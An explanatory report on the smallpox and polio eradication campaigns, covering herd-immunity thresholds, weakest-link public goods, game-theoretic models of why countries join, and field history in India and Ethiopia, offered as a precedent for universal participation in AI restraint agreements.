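# Smallpox and polio eradication as precedents for universal participation in AI agreements

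## Why eradication depends on every country

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. A worldwide campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) ended its natural spread in 1977, and the WHO's member states declared it eradicated at the 1980 World Health Assembly. Polio may be next. Since 1988, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership that includes the WHO and Rotary International, has pushed the naturally occurring virus back to two countries, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Eradication has to succeed in every country, because a virus that survives in one can return to all the others.

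People who work on agreements to restrain dangerous AI study these campaigns because such an agreement could fail in the same way, if a single state or company kept building what all the others had agreed not to build. The smallpox campaign also interests them because it ended the disease everywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it, and the WHO had no power to punish countries that refused.

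### How an infection dies out

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner (2008), in *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*, illustrate it with a model of smallpox that Theophil Lotz drew up in the late nineteenth century. Lotz assumed an R0 of 2, so one case leads to two, then four, then eight. If vaccination halves the number of people each case infects, one case leads to only one more, and the outbreak stops growing.

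The same reasoning works for any R0. Let p stand for the immune share of a population whose members mix at random. A case that would have infected R0 people now infects only R = (1 − p) × R0, because the other contacts are immune. While R is above one the disease spreads. Once R falls below one, each round of cases is smaller than the last, and the chain breaks off. Setting R equal to one gives the critical vaccination level:

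p_c = 1 − 1/R0

A campaign can therefore end a disease without vaccinating everybody. When the immune share of the population is above p_c, even people without immunity are fairly safe, because an outbreak among them soon ends for lack of others to infect. Epidemiologists call this herd immunity.

*Protecting the Herd*, a review of mass vaccination, uses an R0 of 4.9 for smallpox, which gives a threshold p_c of 1 − 1/4.9, or about 80 per cent. For polio, the economist Scott Barrett uses an R0 of about 6 in *Global Disease Eradication*, which gives a p_c of about 83 per cent. The smallpox figure is especially uncertain. Nishiura and colleagues report R0 estimates from 3.5 to 6.0 in one analysis and up to 6.9 in another, which would put the threshold between 71 and 86 per cent.

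Field results departed even further from the formula. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) reports that outbreaks continued in India when apparently 80 per cent of the population had been vaccinated. Yet smallpox disappeared from Sierra Leone with 66 per cent vaccinated and from Mali with 51 per cent. The paper offers an explanation for each result. R0 may rise with crowding, which would have raised India's threshold. In West Africa, health workers promptly investigated each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it, which concentrated immunity where the virus was. The formula is therefore a fair guide to what blanket vaccination has to achieve in an average place, but it does not reliably show the least effort that could work.

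### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health officials give fixed meanings to three words that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech, and Barrett defines each by comparing the share of a country's population that is immune with p_c.

Control is public action that keeps a disease below the level people would reach by protecting only themselves. The definition rests on Barrett's result that, in an isolated country, people left to their own choices will not end a disease. Let c be the price of vaccination plus the risk of side effects, and b the harm from infection. An unvaccinated person's risk falls as others get vaccinated and reaches zero when coverage reaches p_c, so nobody would then accept even a small c for protection. Coverage therefore settles short of the threshold, at p_c − c/(b × R0). With an R0 of 6 and b ten times c, coverage stops just under 82 per cent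 when it needs to pass 83, so the virus keeps circulating.

Elimination means stopping a disease from spreading within one country, which in the model requires at least a share p_c of the population to be immune. Infected travellers can still arrive, but they cannot set off an epidemic while immunity stays at that level. Elimination can be undone, as when smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa and when refugees from a civil war brought it back to Bangladesh. A country that has eliminated a disease must therefore keep vaccinating as long as the disease exists anywhere else.

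Eradication is elimination in every country at the same time. If p1 is the immune share in the first country, p2 in the second, and so on through all N countries where the disease is endemic (constantly present), then eradication requires

min(p1, p2, …, pN) ≥ p_c

A high world average immunisation rate is not enough to meet this condition. Suppose ten countries of equal size face a disease with polio's R0 of 6. Nine of them immunise 95 per cent of their people and the tenth immunises 50 per cent, so the average is 90.5 per cent, above the threshold of 83. In each of the nine, a case infects 0.3 others on average, and imported infections die out. In the tenth, a case infects three others on average, so the virus circulates there indefinitely and travellers keep carrying it abroad. Raising coverage in the nine to 100 per cent would increase the average but would not stop the virus circulating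 in the tenth. Barrett notes that the average would be sufficient only if people mixed evenly across the world, so that a resident of the tenth country was as likely to meet a foreigner as a neighbour.

The same logic holds inside a country, where some campaigns ran into trouble despite good national figures. The Center for Global Development's case history *Eradicating Smallpox* describes Indian districts that reached 90 per cent coverage and still had outbreaks. Vaccinators had quotas to fill, so they went to the people who were easiest to reach. They vaccinated some schoolchildren many times and missed children who did not attend school. Barrett (2004) writes in *Eradication versus control* that eradication depends on the locality with the least favourable conditions, which for polio he thought might be the state of Kano in Nigeria. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global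 Public Goods' *Infectious Disease* (2006) suggests that a disease's last stronghold might be a small village in a remote region at war. Countries sign up to a campaign, but its success may depend on a place that the national government barely reaches.

### Weakest-link, summation and best-shot goods

Economists call a benefit a public good when nobody can be excluded from it and one party's use leaves no less for others. Smallpox eradication is a clear case. The traditional theory assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that contributions can also combine in other ways, and that how they combine changes how people behave.

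A summation good is a shared benefit whose level is the total of all contributions. Neighbours who collect money for a playground produce one, and so do countries that cut greenhouse gas emissions, since a tonne counts the same whoever cuts it. The level of a best-shot good depends only on the largest contribution. A quiz team needs only one member who knows the answer, and the world needs only one laboratory to discover a vaccine. The level of a weakest-link good depends only on the smallest contribution, as when a convoy crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke and the sea comes in over the lowest one.

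Todd Sandler and Daniel Arce applied this scheme to public health in *A conceptual framework for understanding global and transnational public goods for health* (2002). They classify health measures partly by how contributions combine, and use the classification to judge which ones need international cooperation. Barrett quotes their conclusion, from a 2001 paper, that the success of eradication "hinges on the country that does the least". A single disease can involve all three kinds of good. Discovering the vaccine is a best-shot problem, paying into a common fund is a summation problem, and stopping transmission everywhere is a weakest-link problem.

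The type of public good affects how much people gain from free riding, which means leaving the effort to others and enjoying the result. One household can skip the playground collection and still use the swings, but an islander who neglects the dyke is flooded along with everyone else, so shirking gains much less. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction in experiments with a sequential design. As the theory implies, they found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. Their experimental subjects were in a different position from a government that weighs a vaccination campaign against a war or an election.

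Varian argues in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that weakest-link systems also become less reliable as they grow, whereas systems that depend on total effort become more reliable. The paper's example is computer security, where one careless administrator can undo the care of the others. Each party will match the others' effort only up to the point where more effort is no longer worth it to that party, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all. When parties are added at random, the chance rises that one of them has a very low ratio. A goal that needs every country in the world involves about the largest weakest-link system possible.

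Brooks's objection to the island story also applies to disease. An islander can stay dry whatever her neighbours do by building a dyke round her whole plot, including the inland side, though she has to pay for an extra side. A country that eliminates a disease within its borders protects itself in the same way. Barrett gives the example of measles, which the United States has eliminated, so Americans benefit little from further control of it in poor countries. But no country can eradicate a disease alone, however much it spends. The weakest-link description therefore fits eradication exactly but not protection from disease in general, and a country that has eliminated a disease at home may be in no hurry to help eradicate it in the last places where it survives.

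### Why these two diseases were candidates

Neither smallpox nor polio has an animal reservoir, a population of animals in which the virus persists and from which it could infect people again. If either did, a threshold that every country could reach would not have been enough to eradicate it. An earlier campaign against yellow fever, which also circulates among monkeys, failed. Both smallpox and polio also have long-lasting vaccines. The freeze-dried smallpox vaccine of the early 1950s needed no cold storage, and a single vaccination prevented infection for at least a decade.

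The two diseases differ most in how easily health workers can find cases. Smallpox caused a distinctive rash, first on the face and then on the hands, forearms and trunk. Nishiura and colleagues calculate that less than a quarter of transmission took place before the rash appeared. If a patient would otherwise have infected six people, isolation just before the rash would cut the number to about 1.4, and vaccinating the patient's contacts could then bring it below one. Spread usually required close and sustained contact. Meltzer and colleagues report that 161 people were exposed to Ali Maow Maalin, the last person to catch smallpox naturally, and none fell ill, although at least 12 of them were unvaccinated and had face-to-face contact with him.

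Even visible cases go uncounted unless someone reports them. In 1959, 63 countries reported a total of 77,555 smallpox cases, and it later became clear that the reports may have covered as few as one case in a hundred.

Polio is much harder to detect than smallpox. The virus lives in the gut and spreads through traces of faeces on hands, food or water. Katrine Wallace, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, writes in an article republished by NDTV that most infected people never feel ill and that about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. Paralysis is therefore a late and unreliable sign of an outbreak. If each infection has an independent one-in-200 chance of causing paralysis, 200 infections will leave nobody paralysed more than a third of the time. Officials who rely on paralysis cases can believe that they have eliminated a virus that is still spreading. In October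 2025 scientists found wild poliovirus in Hamburg's sewage, genetically matched to virus from Afghanistan. Someone had carried it more than 3,000 miles, probably without symptoms. It paralysed nobody in Germany, where most children have been vaccinated.

### The two campaigns in outline

Smallpox:

- 1959: The World Health Assembly approves a worldwide campaign that the Soviet Union had proposed the year before, with a promise of 25 million doses of vaccine. The plan relies on national programmes and makes slow progress.
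- 1967: The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme starts on 1 January. The disease is endemic in 31 countries and kills an estimated 1.5 to 2 million people a year.
- 1977: Somalia records the last endemic case in October.
- 1980: In May, after two more years of searching, the World Health Assembly declares smallpox eradicated.

Polio:

- 1988: The World Health Assembly resolves to eradicate polio by the year 2000, and the GPEI begins work. The disease paralyses about 350,000 children that year, in 125 countries.
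- 2000: The target year passes with the virus still circulating. As late as 2004, Barrett could write that the initiative expected to bring cases to zero by about 2005.
- 2026: Cases are down by more than 99 per cent since 1988. Of the three types of wild poliovirus, only type 1 remains, and it is endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

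## When it pays a country to take part

A government that could eliminate a disease may decide not to, and its decision depends partly on what other governments do. Barrett modelled that choice in 2003, assuming that every country faces the same disease and can buy the same vaccine at the same cost.

As in Barrett's account of an isolated country, a government weighs the cost of vaccination, c, against the harm from infection, b. It also applies a discount rate, r, the yearly percentage by which it marks down future costs and benefits. At 3 per cent, losing 3 every year for ever is as bad as losing 100 today, because the present value of a yearly sum is that sum divided by r. The last quantity, α (alpha), is the share of infection risk that arises at home. It is 1 for an isolated country and falls as more people cross the border. Barrett thinks air travel and trade have reduced α considerably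 over the past fifty years.

Let p be the immune share of one country's population and q the average immune share in the other countries. The country's yearly loss per head is

c × p + b × R0 × [α(1 − p) + (1 − α)(1 − q)] × (1 − p)

The first term is the cost of vaccination. The second is the harm from infection, which depends on the share of people who lack immunity, (1 − p), and on their risk of exposure to the virus. A share α of that risk comes from unvaccinated people at home and the rest from unvaccinated people abroad. Barrett drops a constant that scales the risk, so the losses are in arbitrary units and only comparisons between them are meaningful.

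### How control differs from eradication

When other countries vaccinate more, a country imports fewer infections, so each further vaccination at home prevents less harm. Its government's best response is then to vaccinate less. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes.

Barrett's 2003 paper has no numerical example, so the figures from here on were calculated for this report from his equations, using illustrative values: R0 = 5, which makes the critical vaccination level 80 per cent, r = 3 per cent, α = 0.5 and b = 1. If c is 3, every country settles at 60 per cent coverage. If all but one then go up to 70 per cent, the remaining country does best by dropping to 55. All of them would be slightly better off if they all stayed at 70, but each would gain by lowering its own coverage. Barrett therefore expects too little disease control worldwide. Since the WHO cannot force governments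 to do more, he suggests making vaccine cheaper, perhaps through bulk purchases, so that each government wants to use more.

Eradication can reverse this. Suppose all the other countries have reached 80 per cent coverage, so the virus survives only in the last country and imported infections have stopped. If that country's government aimed only to control the disease, it would let coverage fall to 30 per cent and lose about 1.8 a year to vaccination and illness, which is equivalent to losing 59 today. It could instead raise coverage to 80 per cent and pay 2.4 only once, because the disease would then be gone and nobody would need the vaccine again. Barrett calls the money saved on future vaccination a dividend.

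The dividend also explains why a government should not hold a disease just short of extinction for years. *Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) shows with a dynamic model that when eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, never a high rate kept up indefinitely. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi, 2015), a review of the economic literature, summarises a 2007 estimate by Thompson for polio. Routine immunisation for 20 years might cost about $3.5 billion and leave 200,000 paralytic cases a year, while holding cases to about 1,500 a year could cost about $10 billion without eradicating the virus.

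### Four cases

In his 2004 paper, Barrett distinguishes four situations, according to the costs and benefits of eradication.

If eradicating a disease would cost the world more than it would save, countries control it instead, which is the best outcome available to them.

At the other extreme, every country may gain so much from eliminating the disease that it does so on its own, and the disease disappears without any agreement.

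The coordination game lies between these extremes. No country gains by eliminating the disease while others still have it, but each gains by doing so once all the others have eliminated it. This game has two Nash equilibria, situations in which no country gains by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. Every country merely controls the disease in the first equilibrium and eliminates it in the second. All countries prefer the second, and each needs only an assurance that the others will eliminate the disease too.

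In a prisoner's dilemma, the last country with the disease would lose by eliminating it, although the world would gain. The only equilibrium is then one without eradication, and countries' assurances that they will eliminate the disease do not help. Barrett concludes that somebody would have to enforce eradication. But Article 21 of the WHO's constitution only lets it adopt regulations against the international spread of disease, and does not let it punish states that ignore them.

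### The last country's sum

Now suppose that vaccination is much more expensive than in the earlier example, with c at 50. If no country vaccinates, each loses b × R0 = 5 a year, and these losses have a present value of 166.7. A country that raised its coverage to 80 per cent alone would pay 40 every year to keep the disease out, and infections from abroad would still cost it 0.6, so it would do better to do nothing.

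Once all the others have eliminated the disease, the remaining country's yearly loss if it does nothing is

α × b × R0 × p_c = 0.5 × 1 × 5 × 0.8 = 2

The last country's annual loss has fallen from 5 to 2 without any effort of its own, mostly because no infections now come from abroad. A loss of 2 a year has a present value of 66.7, and elimination has a one-time cost of 0.8 × 50 = 40, so the country joins. Every country pays 40 to avoid a loss with a present value of 166.7.

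At c = 100, elimination costs 80, which is less than half of what each country loses if nobody acts. But the last country refuses, because it would pay 80 to avoid a loss of 66.7. The others could make up the difference by paying it 13.3. With ten countries, that would be about 1.5 from each of the other nine, who each gain 86.7 from eradication.

With the other values fixed, the cost of vaccinating one person decides which of Barrett's cases applies:

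| Cost of vaccinating one person (c) | What countries do without enforcement or payments | Barrett's case |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | Each eliminates the disease, even if others only control it | Done unilaterally |
| 1.5 to 83.3 | Each eliminates it if sure that all the others will | Coordination game |
| 83.3 to 208.3 | The last country refuses, though all would gain | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 208.3 | Nobody eliminates it, and the effort would cost more than it saved | Not worth doing |

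When vaccination is too expensive to repeat every year, the last country joins if c is no more than α × b × R0 / r, and eradication is worth it for the world if c is no more than b × R0 / (r × p_c). The first limit is α × p_c times the second. Here α × p_c is 0.4, so the last country joins only if the cost is at most 40 per cent of the highest cost worthwhile for the world.

More travel lowers that percentage. If α falls to 0.2, the last country's loss drops to 0.8 a year, a present value of 26.7, so it refuses even at c = 50. Most of its risk used to come from abroad, and other countries have removed that part at their own expense. A higher discount rate has a similar effect. A government that discounts at 6 per cent values a loss of 2 a year at 33.3, so it refuses to pay 40.

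A more contagious disease gives the last country more reason to act. Epidemiologists usually consider a low R0 an advantage because it lowers the threshold. Barrett points out that a high R0 also increases the harm from leaving the disease alone, and in his model this outweighs the effect of the higher threshold. With an R0 of 10, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, but the last country's loss rises to 4.5 a year, worth 150, so it would pay 90 for elimination at c = 100. This assumes that the last people cost no more to reach than the first, which is doubtful. Sicuri and colleagues cite a study of lymphatic filariasis, a parasitic disease, in which control was more cost-effective than elimination over ten years because the last few infected people were so expensive to cure.

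The payment of 13.3 also raises a problem that the model doesn't resolve. If all countries are identical, each would prefer to be the one that gets paid. The last country could also demand much more than 13.3, because the other nine have already paid for their campaigns and would lose that investment if the disease returned. That country gains nothing from the disease itself, whereas some weak links, including companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), may profit directly from holding out.

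### Why emissions treaties do not hold together in the same way

Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are a summation good. Suppose each of ten countries can make a cut that costs it 2.5 and is worth 1 to every one of the ten. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. If one leaves the treaty, the other nine still gain 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 each by cutting, so they continue. The country that left gains 9 at no cost, which is more than the 7.5 it gained as a member.

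More countries leave for the same reason until three are left. The treaty holds there because if one of the three left, the other two would each bear a cost of 2.5 for a benefit of 2. They would stop cutting, and the country that left would lose its own gain of 0.5. If a cut costs 9.5 instead, all ten countries stay in, because the rest would lose by cutting if any one left. But each country then gains only 0.5.

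*A Theory of International Co-operation* derives this pattern from a similar model, a linear prisoner's dilemma with many players. A treaty without outside enforcement can hold some 200 countries together only when the gains from cooperation are small. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had also found, with two other models, that such treaties can do little. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN food agency (FAO), is more hopeful about problems that involve only a few countries and cites the four-country North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success.

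Eradication is different because the last country's action ends the disease completely, and the country keeps the whole of its own benefit. In the example with c = 50, a country that stayed out would save 40 but lose 66.7, so it has reason to take part without any threat of punishment. This result doesn't depend on the number of countries, so the last of 200 has as much reason to finish as the last of ten. With emissions, a country's own cut brings it the same small benefit however many others have already acted.

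This advantage disappears if vaccination can never stop. In *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) assume that countries must vaccinate indefinitely, either because infections keep arriving from elsewhere or because a related germ might replace the eliminated one. They simulate 15 identical countries facing a disease with an R0 of 5, and let each decide whether to join a coalition that sets its coverage jointly. Only a coalition of three is stable. Larger ones achieve higher coverage, but that protects outsiders too, so members do better by leaving. The disease spreads as in Barrett's model, but without the dividend from ending vaccination, governments behave much as they do over emissions.

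Klepac and colleagues find that threatening to restrict travel from countries that stay out can bring all 15 countries into the coalition. Under the restrictions, outsiders would lose the protection they had been getting for free. The threat makes the full coalition stable, and its members never have to impose the restrictions. It works only if carrying it out would be worth the cost to the coalition, and the paper cites an estimate that extensive restrictions would cost the United States 0.8 per cent of its national income.

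Whether it pays a country to help eradicate polio therefore depends heavily on whether vaccination can end afterwards. In 2004 Barrett estimated that stopping vaccination would save the world $1.5 billion a year, including about $230 million for the United States, and he considered eradication a Nash equilibrium if vaccination could stop.

### When countries are unequal

Barrett's 2003 model assumes identical countries and has no equilibrium in which some eliminate a disease while others keep it. Yet rich countries eliminated smallpox before the global campaign began, and many have since eliminated measles.

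The model probably underestimates how often countries will act alone, partly because it counts the full cost of coverage every year, as if immunity lasted only a year. A real programme vaccinates mainly newborns once it has reached everybody else. If 3 per cent of the population is born each year and c = 50, a country acting alone would pay 40 at the start and 1.2 a year afterwards. Including imported infections, its total loss would be worth about 100 today, compared with 166.7 for doing nothing, so it would eliminate the disease without waiting for other countries.

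Countries also differ in wealth and disease burden. Klepac and colleagues simulate eight countries in which an infection costs the last country fifteen times as much as the first. When each country chooses its own vaccination coverage, the levels range from zero to above the 80 per cent threshold. Even the country with the highest coverage has cases, because infections keep arriving from its neighbours. Full cooperation would raise coverage in the first country from zero to more than 30 per cent. The first two countries would be worse off for taking part, but the coalition as a whole would save enough to compensate them, whichever country joins last.

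Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, reach a similar conclusion for COVID-19. They treat outbreak control, not only eradication, as a weakest-link good. Each country has a level of effort it would choose if every other country matched it, and the lowest of these levels determines the outcome. When countries are identical, that level is also best for the world, and they need only coordinate on it. When they differ, the best level for the world is higher than the least willing country would choose. That country would lose by joining an agreement to do more, so the others have to pay it to join.

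Caparrós and Finus show that with such payments, even a treaty of all countries can be stable. Inequality helps if most countries want roughly the same modest level of effort, and one or two want far more and can afford to pay. If any member leaves such a treaty, the whole agreement can collapse, and the leaver then loses both its payment and the benefit of other countries' effort. Caparrós and Finus therefore expect global cooperation between rich and poor countries to be easier than cooperation within the European Union, where countries want more similar things. This also fits smallpox, since the United States alone stood to gain enough to justify paying the whole international cost of eradication.

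In their theory, the distributions of countries that make a treaty most stable also tend to make its total gains small. The paper does not test whether the real distribution of countries in 2020 had the required shape. The theory also assumes that a reluctant country will accept money for its effort, but a government might refuse for reasons that no payment would change.

### When governments doubt each other

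A coordination game is easy to solve if every government knows what the others will do, but in practice a government has to spend money before it can be sure. Suppose a country at c = 50 must pay its 40 before it learns whether the others will finish, and the money is wasted if they do not. It avoids a loss of 66.7 only if they succeed, so it should join only if it thinks their chance of success is above 60 per cent. With nine other countries, each would need an almost 95 per cent chance of finishing for their joint chance to reach 60 per cent.

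Taking part was far easier to justify for smallpox. Barrett estimates that India gained about $150 million a year from eradication, about the same as the United States, and that eliminating the disease cost India only about $17 million extra. At a 3 per cent discount rate, that gain is worth about $5 billion, so even a 1 per cent chance of success would have justified the expense. Governments still hesitated at first, which Barrett attributes partly to the failure of earlier eradication campaigns, above all the one against malaria.

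Experiments show that doubt about what others will do can keep a group from reaching an outcome that all its members want. Caparrós and Finus describe a game in which each player in a group picks a number from 1 to 7, representing effort, and earnings depend on the player's own number and the lowest number in the group. If everyone picks 7, each earns 130. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 earns only 10, whereas picking 1 guarantees 70. The best outcome is clearly for everyone to pick 7, and nobody can gain by switching alone. But when groups played repeatedly, the average choice fell below 2 and the lowest choice soon came close to 1.

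Their explanation is that players expect one another to make mistakes. Suppose a player is in a group of eight, and each of the other seven picks 7 with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise picks 1. The chance that all seven pick 7 is less than half, so choosing 7 earns about 67 on average, less than the guaranteed 70. If 190 other countries were each 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them delivered would be about 15 per cent.

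Treaties helped in the laboratory. In another version of the game, players could form a team if everyone who had signed up confirmed. Each member then proposed a number, and the lowest proposal applied to all of them, so no member could be left at 7 while a teammate dropped to 1. Players confirmed their teams in 90 per cent of cases, and the lowest numbers were typically between 4 and 7. Caparrós and Finus conclude that a consensus rule, which people often blame for weak agreements, can protect those who commit themselves. But the players were identical and could not pay one another, and a team's choice took effect automatically, whereas a government that votes for a vaccination target still has to meet it.

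### When a government is not one person

Barrett's model treats each country as a single decision-maker who counts every infection and every vaccination. In a real government, the people who pay for a campaign are not the people who benefit from it, and Barrett thinks this is one reason money for smallpox eradication was so hard to raise. Nobody opposed eradication, but its large gains were spread so thinly across each country's population that hardly anyone had reason to lobby for it. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that the campaign very nearly failed even though, in theory, neither elimination nor its financing should have suffered from free riding.

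The model also assumes that a government which decides to immunise 80 per cent of its people will succeed. India and many other poor countries had strong reasons of their own to eliminate smallpox, and had tried to do so before the international campaign reached them. According to Barrett, they failed because they lacked the technical and managerial expertise.

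## How smallpox was ended in countries that could not do it alone

Most countries where smallpox survived into the late 1960s wanted to be rid of it. People feared the disease, and many governments were already paying for vaccination. But India and other countries lacked technical and managerial expertise, and many also lacked reliable vaccine and vehicles. Barrett therefore distinguishes the cooperation that smallpox required, in which outsiders supplied part of the means, from coordination, for which assurances are enough. Ethiopia and Somalia, the last two countries with the disease, fit this pattern less well, because both were short of means but their governments also obstructed the campaign for a time.

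### Vaccine and needles

In many countries the vaccine was poor. Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who directed the WHO's campaign, recalls in the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) that perhaps 80 per cent or more of the vaccine intended for the programme in 1967 was seriously substandard. In the 1950s Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute had found a practical way to freeze-dry vaccine on a commercial scale, so that it survived more than a month at 37°C, but only a few of the more than 40 laboratories making smallpox vaccine used his method. Laboratories that checked quality at all tried a batch on eight to ten rabbits or people and released it if most developed some sort of lesion.

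A government could run a large vaccination campaign yet immunise few people. Somalia vaccinated 194,000 people in 1966, but a study the next year found that only 14 per cent of first vaccinations had worked. Ethiopia began making freeze-dried vaccine in the mid-1960s but could not test its potency because it lacked fertile eggs. A WHO reference laboratory eventually examined the vaccine and found it unsatisfactory.

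Outsiders could raise vaccine quality without changing anything else about a country. Laboratories in the Netherlands and Canada tested samples independently, consultants wrote a production manual, and UNICEF supplied freeze-drying machines. The Soviet Union donated most of the vaccine. By 1973 all the vaccine in use met the required standards.

The bifurcated needle, a new two-pronged needle, used only a quarter of the usual vaccine dose. According to the Center for Global Development, 1,000 needles cost $5, and vaccinators could boil or flame each one and reuse it hundreds of times. Henderson says that a new vaccinator needed no more than 15 minutes' training, could readily average 500 vaccinations a day and succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Difficult terrain lowered the daily average, to about 50 in the mountains of Democratic Yemen.

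Henderson considers heat-stable vaccine of assured potency and better vaccination technique even more critical than the campaign's famous change of strategy. He cites Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi, which eliminated smallpox with good vaccine before they could set up the new system. These countries could already vaccinate, and their efforts succeeded once the vaccine worked.

### Finding cases instead of vaccinating everyone

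The original plan was hard for a weak state to carry out, because it required vaccinating at least 80 per cent of the population, including newborns and people who moved about. In 1964 the WHO raised the target to the entire population. The 1966 plan added a second method, surveillance and containment. Every health centre and hospital was to report its number of smallpox cases each week, even if it had none. A team of two or three then went to where cases had been reported, vaccinated everyone in the immediate area and looked for further cases.

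The medical article *Smallpox* describes the refined method that field staff used to contain outbreaks. They isolated the patient at or near home, supplied food, and paid a guard to stand watch day and night until the scabs had fallen off. They traced and vaccinated everyone the patient had met since falling ill, along with the neighbours and the villages within five kilometres. They drew maps and counted the residents of each house to check whether they had missed anyone. They also telegraphed or telephoned the places where the patient had probably caught the disease and those the patient had visited since.

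This lowered the demands on the state, because a government now needed to know where the virus was rather than run a health service that reached everybody. Ordinary people could usually tell health workers where it was. In Indonesia, one worker could list the outbreaks over a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of a child with the rash. Henderson found that children between 8 and 12 knew almost everything that happened in their villages. In Ethiopia, searchers went to weekly markets, where people came on foot from 10 or 15 miles away.

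In Ethiopia, the method required much less vaccination. Field staff performed about 15.5 million vaccinations between 1971 and the end of 1976, in a population of about 27 million. They reached at most 57 per cent of the people, and fewer if anyone was vaccinated twice, yet transmission stopped. Vaccination was not the only reason, because many Ethiopians were immune from past infection or from variolation, the older practice of deliberately infecting a healthy person with material from a patient's sores.

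### India

India had between 550 and 600 million people, many of whom travelled, and its reporting system worked poorly. Health units reported cases, but the reports passed through a hierarchy of offices that delayed and sometimes changed them, so teams usually heard of an outbreak too late to contain it. Many officials also still believed in mass vaccination. *Smallpox Eradication*, a retrospective on the campaign's African origins, calls persuading the national and state health authorities the big hurdle in India. One official, Dutta, called in favours and threatened to resign to get the new strategy adopted, according to India Currents' *The Smallpox Story*.

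The intensified campaign began in September 1973. About 130,000 health workers periodically searched whole states for ten days at a time instead of waiting for reports, visiting every village at first and eventually every house. They aimed to reach 90 per cent of houses every two months, and containment teams followed behind. The early searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none, and thousands of unrecorded outbreaks. Accepting a Lasker Award for the WHO, Henderson (1976) recalled that India and Bangladesh had counted smallpox cases in the tens of thousands less than two years earlier. Yet health workers found India's last case little more than 18 months after the first search. The last case in Asia was Rahima Banu, a three-year-old girl on Bhola Island in Bangladesh, on 16 October 1975.

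India had enough staff to send 130,000 people door to door, but it lacked a way of directing them to the virus. Acquiring one was cheap, since Barrett puts the extra cost at about $17 million and the gain at about $150 million a year, which implies that India recovered its outlay in about six weeks. The Center for Global Development cites a much higher estimate of what smallpox cost India, about $700 million a year in lost economic output, plus $12 million for patient care.

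By 1976 India was helping other countries. It sent two people to Bhutan to select and train a handful of local officials for a smallpox search, according to *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence*.

Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. *Reassessing the Foundations of Smallpox Eradication* (Bhattacharya and Campani 2020) questions histories prepared or sponsored by the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) that credit a small group of Americans with working out the method in West and Central Africa and carrying it from country to country. *Struggling to a monumental triumph* (Bhattacharya 2007) stresses the part that Indian and international field officials played in India. The house searches support this view. The central component of the 1966 plan was case reporting by health centres, which did not work in India, so the people running the campaign there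 had to replace it with the searches.

### Coercion in South Asia

Containment also made each refusal more serious. A mass campaign that needs 80 per cent coverage can miss one person in five, but a team containing an outbreak needs the specific people around it to accept vaccination at once.

Some teams used force, though coerced vaccination was not common in South Asia or elsewhere, according to Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*. The article cites the historian Paul Greenough's finding that campaign staff in India and Bangladesh sometimes relied on heavy-handed methods. In Bihar in 1975, for example, health officials took police with them to a tribal villager's home. The historian Randall Packard saw a tendency among aid workers to believe their mission entitled them to disregard local customs and laws.

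Greenough concludes that intimidation and coercion helped contain outbreaks in the short run, but that the resulting resentment may have turned people against later vaccination campaigns. The long-term effect is hard to isolate because India was running a coercive family-planning campaign at the same time. Chandrakant Pandav, a smallpox worker, told California Healthline that he often met hesitancy and resistance when he entered a community. Any later distrust of vaccinators could have come from either campaign, or both.

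Some apparent refusals had practical causes. The article in Nepali Times also reports criticism that the WHO programme did too little to explain vaccination and often offered it at hours when working people could not come. Similarly, Somali vaccinators in Mogadishu in 1976 at first worked only in daylight, when most adults were out. They then began vaccinating patients' contacts at night as well, and the city reported its last case in January 1977.

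### Ethiopia

In 1971, Ethiopia became the last country with endemic smallpox to join the eradication campaign. *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, describes a country of 25.5 million people and 362 physicians, where more than 85 per cent of people lived over 30 kilometres from an all-weather road. Ethiopians spoke 70 languages and dialects, and staff sometimes had to question villagers through two or three interpreters in succession.

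For nearly three years the main obstacle in Ethiopia was the Ministry of Health. The country had a malaria eradication programme with 8,000 workers and a budget of more than $8 million a year, mostly from foreign donors. An American malaria adviser and his Ethiopian counterpart persuaded the minister that a smallpox campaign would fatally compromise the malaria programme, and the ministry would not even let WHO smallpox staff visit. In October 1969, while the minister was abroad, a subordinate accepted another proposal for a visit, and Henderson flew in at once with a colleague. When the minister returned, he gave them two weeks to draft a plan and showed little interest in it. Kurt Weithaler, an Austrian doctor who ran the Imperial Guard's hospital, then showed the plan to the Emperor, who ordered the minister to support it.

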